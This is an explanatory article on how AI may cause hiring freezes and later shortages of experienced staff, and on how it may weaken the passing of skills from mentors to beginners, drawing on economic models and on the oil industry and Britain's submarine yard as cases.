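The firm ends up a third smaller, with the same ratio of juniors to seniors as before. People who looked for their first job in year 1 found none, while those who looked a year later found 40 openings, as many as before AI. Friebel and colleagues call the people who enter the job market during the freeze a "lost cohort".

The number of juniors falls this sharply because the model has no dismissal costs. The firm begins year 1 with 60 juniors who have neither left nor qualified, and it dismisses them all. If it kept them and gave them a full share of the work, it would hire nobody for two years and about 17 people in the third. Protecting existing juniors would therefore prolong the hiring freeze for people trying to enter. Friebel and colleagues note that dismissal costs need not change the long-run ratio but make the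 path towards it much harder to work out.

### When one freeze leads to another

The firm in the table returns smoothly to its long-run size because each extra senior this year adds only 0.4 seniors next year. An extra senior has an 80% chance of still being there next year, which adds 0.8 seniors on average. But that senior also does the work of two juniors, so the firm employs two fewer juniors, who would have produced an average of 0.4 new seniors. The surplus of seniors therefore shrinks by 60% a year, from 33 to 13, 5 and 2.

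If a senior does the work of many more juniors, each surplus senior costs the firm more than one future senior, and the surplus turns into a shortage. The firm then hires a large group of juniors, who later become a new surplus. These swings occur if:

senior's output ÷ junior's output > share of seniors who stay ÷ (share of juniors who stay × share of those who qualify)

In the example, the right side is 4 and the left side is 2, so there are no swings. Suppose instead that a senior completes six tasks for every one a junior completes, that the firm has 700 tasks, and that AI raises everyone's output by a sixth. The firm again starts with 100 juniors and 100 seniors. The number of juniors it hires each year goes from 40 to 0, then to 120, 0, 48 and 29, before settling at about 34, so a person's chance of a job would depend almost entirely on the year they applied.

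With these rates of leaving and learning, the swings would never die out if a senior did the work of nine or more juniors and unemployed seniors lost their skills quickly. Friebel and colleagues show that the firm could then alternate forever between hiring no juniors and hiring a great many.

Higher pay later may compensate the few juniors hired during a freeze. In a version of the model where juniors' and seniors' work complement each other, these juniors earn more because they become seniors when seniors are scarce. People who enter during the boom find a job easily but later compete with many other seniors.

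The freeze can also follow a hiring boom. If AI makes an industry's product much cheaper and customers buy a lot more of it, new firms enter. There are no spare seniors to staff them, so they hire juniors, and the freeze starts once those juniors have qualified.

If seniors have firm-specific skills, a firm's value dips whenever it is short of them. Firms in the model foresee this but still don't hire extra juniors, because a junior's future value to the firm is less than this year's wage. AI also makes these firms more valuable overall. Even so, Friebel and colleagues suggest that chief executives may need to smooth hiring over time. That advice makes most sense if shortages cause harm that the model leaves out, such as delaying a whole project.

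### Why faster learning changes the ratio for good

Higher productivity changes how many people a firm needs, but not how many juniors it takes to replace each senior who leaves. Faster learning reduces the number of juniors needed per replacement. Suppose AI leaves output per person unchanged but doubles the share of juniors who qualify each year, among those who stay, from a quarter to half. Every 100 juniors now yield 40 new seniors a year instead of 20, so the firm needs only half as many juniors as seniors. It settles at 120 seniors and 60 juniors. Junior employment has fallen by 40% without causing a shortage of seniors.

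If AI makes people learn more slowly, as it did in Shen and Tamkin's experiment with programmers, the firm needs more juniors for each senior. If the qualifying share fell from 25% to 20%, it would need 125 juniors for every 100 seniors. A firm that cut junior hiring because AI had raised productivity, without noticing that its juniors were learning less, would end up with a larger shortage than the table shows.

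Friebel and colleagues looked for these patterns in American job adverts from 2018 to 2025. They classed jobs requiring up to two years' experience as junior and those requiring at least six as senior. After 2022, more technology and finance firms posted no junior adverts, or at most a fifth of their recent level. The number of junior adverts per senior advert also fell. The economists think this lasting fall points more to faster learning than to higher productivity.

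The period since 2022 is too short to tell, because a temporary hiring freeze also lowers the ratio and one "year" in the model could correspond to several real ones. Advertised pay helps only a little more. In finance, the gap between senior and junior pay barely changed, as the basic model predicts for faster learning. In technology, the gap narrowed, which fits only some of the extended versions of the model. Friebel and colleagues present these comparisons as a first description rather than a test.

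### Learning from weaker mentors

An economy could lose skill even if every beginner found a job. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) models people who work first as novices and then as experts. Each novice works for one expert, absorbs that expert's tacit knowledge and becomes equally skilled. In the model, the economy grows because the best experts each teach several novices, which spreads their methods.

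An invented economy has 12 novices and four experts with skill levels of 10, 8, 6 and 4. Each expert needs four novices for routine work, so the best three employ all 12. The weakest can't profitably hire anyone. The next generation has an average skill of 8, the same as the average of the three experts who hired novices.

Software then takes over a quarter of the routine work, so each expert needs only three novices. The best three experts each let one novice go, and the weakest expert hires all three. All 12 novices still have jobs, and output rises at once because a fourth expert is now producing. But the next generation's average skill is 7 instead of 8, and only three people instead of four have learned the best methods. In Ide's model, such effects can slow growth permanently because each weaker generation trains the next.

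Novices don't have the savings or credit to pay to work with the best experts, so those experts have too little reason to keep them on. As a result, the total income of present and future generations can fall even though the technology raises output today.

Automation speeds up growth if it lets the best experts teach more people. Suppose each project needs three novices instead of four, but takes so little supervision that an expert can run two projects. The experts with skills of 10 and 8 then employ all 12 novices, and the next generation's average skill rises to 9. Technologies that create new work for novices also speed up growth, because the best experts hire more of them. Technologies that make novices or machines better at their existing tasks speed up growth only if they let experts take on more novices.

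Ide thinks that generative AI has so far mostly displaced novices rather than let experts expand, perhaps because supervision still takes up so much of experts' attention. The evidence on where displaced beginners go is anecdotal, but some graduates are reportedly joining smaller, mid-tier firms that used to struggle to attract them. Arellano-Bover's finding that young workers' numeracy improved more at large firms makes it plausible that these graduates will learn less. Totals of entry-level jobs would not show any such difference, so researchers would have to track which firms and mentors beginners work with.

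People probably copy their mentors less completely than in the model. A novice with a mediocre mentor can also learn from books, other colleagues or a later employer.

Some of those other sources could shrink too. *The Capability Transfer* describes a 2026 model by Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar in which AI agents replace people's effort to produce general knowledge. Each person gets good advice from AI but contributes less to shared knowledge, which in the extreme disappears. *The Capability Transfer* gives the example of the programming forum Stack Overflow, where users posted more than 200,000 new questions a month at the 2014 peak and about 1,400 in July 2026. The decline began before ChatGPT's release and accelerated afterward.

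### Oil and gas after 1986

Oil companies hired large numbers of engineers and geologists in the 1970s and early 1980s. After the oil price collapsed in 1986, they hired few people for more than a decade. The Society of Petroleum Engineers says this changed after 2000, when prices rose and firms realised that much of their workforce was nearing retirement. According to the NZ Herald, the hiring gap ran from 1985 to 2000.

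The missing recruits left a gap in the age profile. In 2006, the society's professional members were most often aged 45 to 49, according to *After Years, ‘Big Crew Change’ Has Passed, But Learning, Training Challenges Remain*, an article in its magazine, JPT. A few years later, The American Oil & Gas Reporter noted a shortage of members aged 35 to 48. At the Texan oil producer Apache, about half the technical staff were 36 or younger and a third were over 50, leaving only about a sixth in between.

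The industry worried for some 20 years about the coming retirements, which it called the "big crew change". In 2009, more than a third of technical staff in exploration and production were over 50, according to *Human Capital*, a post for the American Petroleum Institute (Van Ryan, 2009). The number of students seeking geoscience degrees had also fallen by 70% since the 1980s. Companies feared a lack of experience more than a lack of talent, according to another JPT article.

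Experience takes years to replace. A 2008 study found that even the fastest companies needed six to seven years to train a new entrant to work autonomously. Offshore Engineer's *Have we got talent?* describes the resulting pressure as a lack of middle management. A company in this position has enough people to start and approve projects but too few to run them.

The costs are hard to measure. Hart Energy reported on an industry study that mentioned lost and delayed projects, inefficiency and workplace accidents alongside the staff shortage. These were companies' own accounts rather than measurements. Oil exploration was also booming, so some of the projects would have run short of staff even with a normal mix of ages in the workforce.

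The hiring freeze was only one cause of the gap in the workforce. After oil prices fell, firms also laid off older, more expensive professionals, according to Control Engineering's *Thirty years later, the industry is losing its best and brightest, again*. Scores of drilling companies went out of business, according to Bloomberg's *Lost Generation Of Oil Workers Leaves Few Options For Next Boom*, and a generation of workers went elsewhere.

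When the wave of retirements finally came, it passed "almost unnoticed". Oil prices fell steeply from late 2014, and over the next two years companies cut jobs while older professionals retired in large numbers. By 2016, the largest age group among the society's members was 30 to 34. Companies lost their veterans when they had less work for them, so the episode did not test how the industry would have managed those departures during a boom. The industry also had help from people who had left their employers but kept working as consultants. JPT reported that the society had almost as many members aged 55 to 59 in 2016 as it had had aged 45 to 49 ten years earlier.

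### Britain's submarine builders

Britain's nuclear submarines come from a single shipyard, at Barrow-in-Furness in north-west England. The yard used to finish one class of submarine as work on the next began, so juniors on one programme could become leaders on a later one. A 2005 study of the yard for the Ministry of Defence by RAND, an American research organisation, found that the navy had usually accepted the first submarines of successive classes eight to ten years apart. The gap was 16 years between the Vanguard and Astute classes.

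The Cold War had ended, and the government had replaced an ambitious design with a cheaper one, which delayed the start. Employment at the yard fell from more than 13,000 to about 3,000. RAND reports in its 2011 study of the Astute programme that many skilled designers and builders were reaching retirement age and leaving. The study has no age profile, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from a lack of younger staff and how much from the loss of experienced ones.

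Britain's Ministry of Defence signed the contract for the first three Astute submarines in 1997. By 2009, the National Audit Office put the cost overrun at £1.35 billion, or 53% of the original price, and the delay to the first submarine at 57 months.

RAND traces several of the problems to lost skills. The yard had not tested and commissioned a submarine in about ten years, or the first of a new class in almost 17. Workers had built from drawings with little detail and relied on experience for the rest. New software produced drawings that prescribed each step, and the change caused confusion and delay. Many suppliers had also left the industry, so the yard could no longer buy parts the designers had planned to reuse.

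In 2003 the ministry asked for help from General Dynamics Electric Boat, an American submarine builder. About 100 of its designers and managers worked on the Astute, roughly a dozen of them in Barrow, and one of its employees eventually became the project's director. Britain could get this help only because the United States had kept designing submarines.

The gap was far from the only cause of the overrun:

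- The ministry expected the design software to save labour, but adapting it to submarines raised costs.
- The main contractor, GEC Marconi, had never designed a submarine.
- The ministry cut its own staff at the yard from 50 to four, so it learned of the problems late.
- The contract contained about 13,000 technical requirements, some of them in conflict.
- The yard changed owners three times in less than five years.
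- Construction began before the design was ready, and workers later had to rip out what they had installed.

In 2005 RAND warned that the gap's effect would be hard to separate from these other factors. Its later study calls the gap a "big contributor" but doesn't estimate its share of the cost.

RAND estimated that Britain needed a core of about 200 designers and engineers to preserve its design skills between programmes. If each cost £100,000 a year (an invented figure), keeping them for ten years would have cost £200 million, or about 15% of the overrun. On this rough calculation, the team would have paid for itself if it had prevented at least that much of the extra cost. It would not have preserved the builders' skills or the suppliers, though.

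RAND criticises the ministry and the industry for not allowing for the time and money needed to rebuild the skills, though it doesn't conclude that the gap itself was necessarily a mistake. People who can lead a submarine design take 10 to 15 years to develop, so a government that cancels one programme may be short of leaders long after it has ordered another. When Britain announced plans in 2025 to build a submarine every 18 months, an analyst told Breaking Defense (2025) that this would require significant investment in people and facilities at Barrow.

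### How markets repair a gap

When experienced people are scarce, their pay rises, which encourages older staff to stay and students to join. In the American oil industry, for example, openings for petroleum engineers began to exceed new graduates around 2002, according to *Dynamics of Engineering Labor Markets* (Lynn, Salzman and Kuehn, 2018). The workforce wasn't growing, but firms had to replace retirees. Pay then rose quickly, and the average petroleum engineer received a 16% increase in 2006 alone.

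Students responded, and the number of bachelor's degrees in petroleum engineering awarded by American universities rose from 252 in 2003 to well over 1,300 in 2015. The number of petroleum engineers at work grew by 58% between 2003 and 2013, to about 37,000. This happened even though the government's careers guide still forecast a decline in the occupation as late as its 2008 edition. Lynn and colleagues use the case to challenge the idea that engineering suffers from a shortage that markets can't correct.

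They also point out that employers have an interest in warning of shortages, because a larger supply of engineers keeps pay down. Some warnings were premature. An American Petroleum Institute survey of 22 companies found that the average engineer was 41 in the mid-2000s. Hart Energy calculated that this left about 14 years to train successors, and suggested that a "perception of scarcity" was driving up demand.

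In the meantime, Apache asked some senior staff to work past retirement age. Other companies recruited from outside the industry or hired consultants to check younger colleagues' work. Japanese firms have similarly turned to mid-career recruits to fill the gap left by the employment ice age. People who had entered the oil industry during the lean years did well. The head of one training company told JPT in 2017 that 40-year-olds had many opportunities because "the line is short now".

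Later retirement eases the shortage of seniors, but it also leaves fewer places for beginners to learn. Suppose seniors in the firm that Friebel and colleagues describe respond to the shortage by leaving at half the usual rate. In year 2, the firm then has 90 seniors instead of 80 and needs 20 juniors instead of 40.

The market was also slow to fill the gap. A student who chose petroleum engineering in 2002 would have graduated in about 2006 and become fully independent in about 2012 or 2013. Oil prices began to collapse in late 2014. By then, universities were producing their largest classes in decades for an industry that was cutting jobs. JPT compared these students with those of the 1980s, many of whom had found no work when they graduated. Oil prices rather than technology caused these swings, but the delay between hiring a beginner and having an expert made them worse, as in Friebel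 and colleagues' model.

Higher pay works best when a firm can find people with the missing skill elsewhere. An oil company could hire from thousands of other firms around the world or bring back someone who had retired. A British submarine yard had no domestic competitor to hire from, and few people would train for an employer that might not design another submarine for years.

### If AI also takes over senior work

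A firm will never run short of seniors if the work that needs them shrinks at least as fast as they leave. In the earlier example, a fifth of seniors leave each year. If AI also takes over a fifth of the remaining human work each year, the firm never needs to replace them or hire another junior. If AI takes over only a tenth each year, the firm needs 20 juniors in year 2 and about 26 in each of years 3 and 4. If the amount of human work stays the same, it needs 40, 56 and 62 in those years.

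*The Capability Transfer* simulates a firm in which AI gradually takes over seniors' work too, and finds that a shortage of seniors can still develop. Juniors using AI take on many tasks that once needed a senior, so their share of the staff rises from 58% to 66% by 2035. But the simulation assumes that people become experts only by doing work that AI can't do, which becomes scarcer over time. From 2032 the firm has too few seniors for the work that still needs them. The loss of output is 1.5% by 2035 and 9% by 2050, so managers would see years of savings before any loss.

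The firm may not be able to rely on its existing seniors to fill the gap, because they can lose skills too. *The Capability Transfer* cites a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies at four Polish centres. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of examinations before the centres introduced an AI detection system, and in 22.4% of those they did without AI in the three months afterwards. Differences between the patients in the two periods might explain part of the fall.

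Firms have to decide whether to train juniors before they know how much senior work AI will take over. Suppose it costs $100,000 to train someone, and that an extra senior would save $250,000 in a shortage but nothing if AI has taken over the work. Training pays if the chance of a shortage is above 40%. If the trainee has an even chance of leaving for another employer first, that threshold rises to 80% for the firm but stays at 40% for the economy as a whole.
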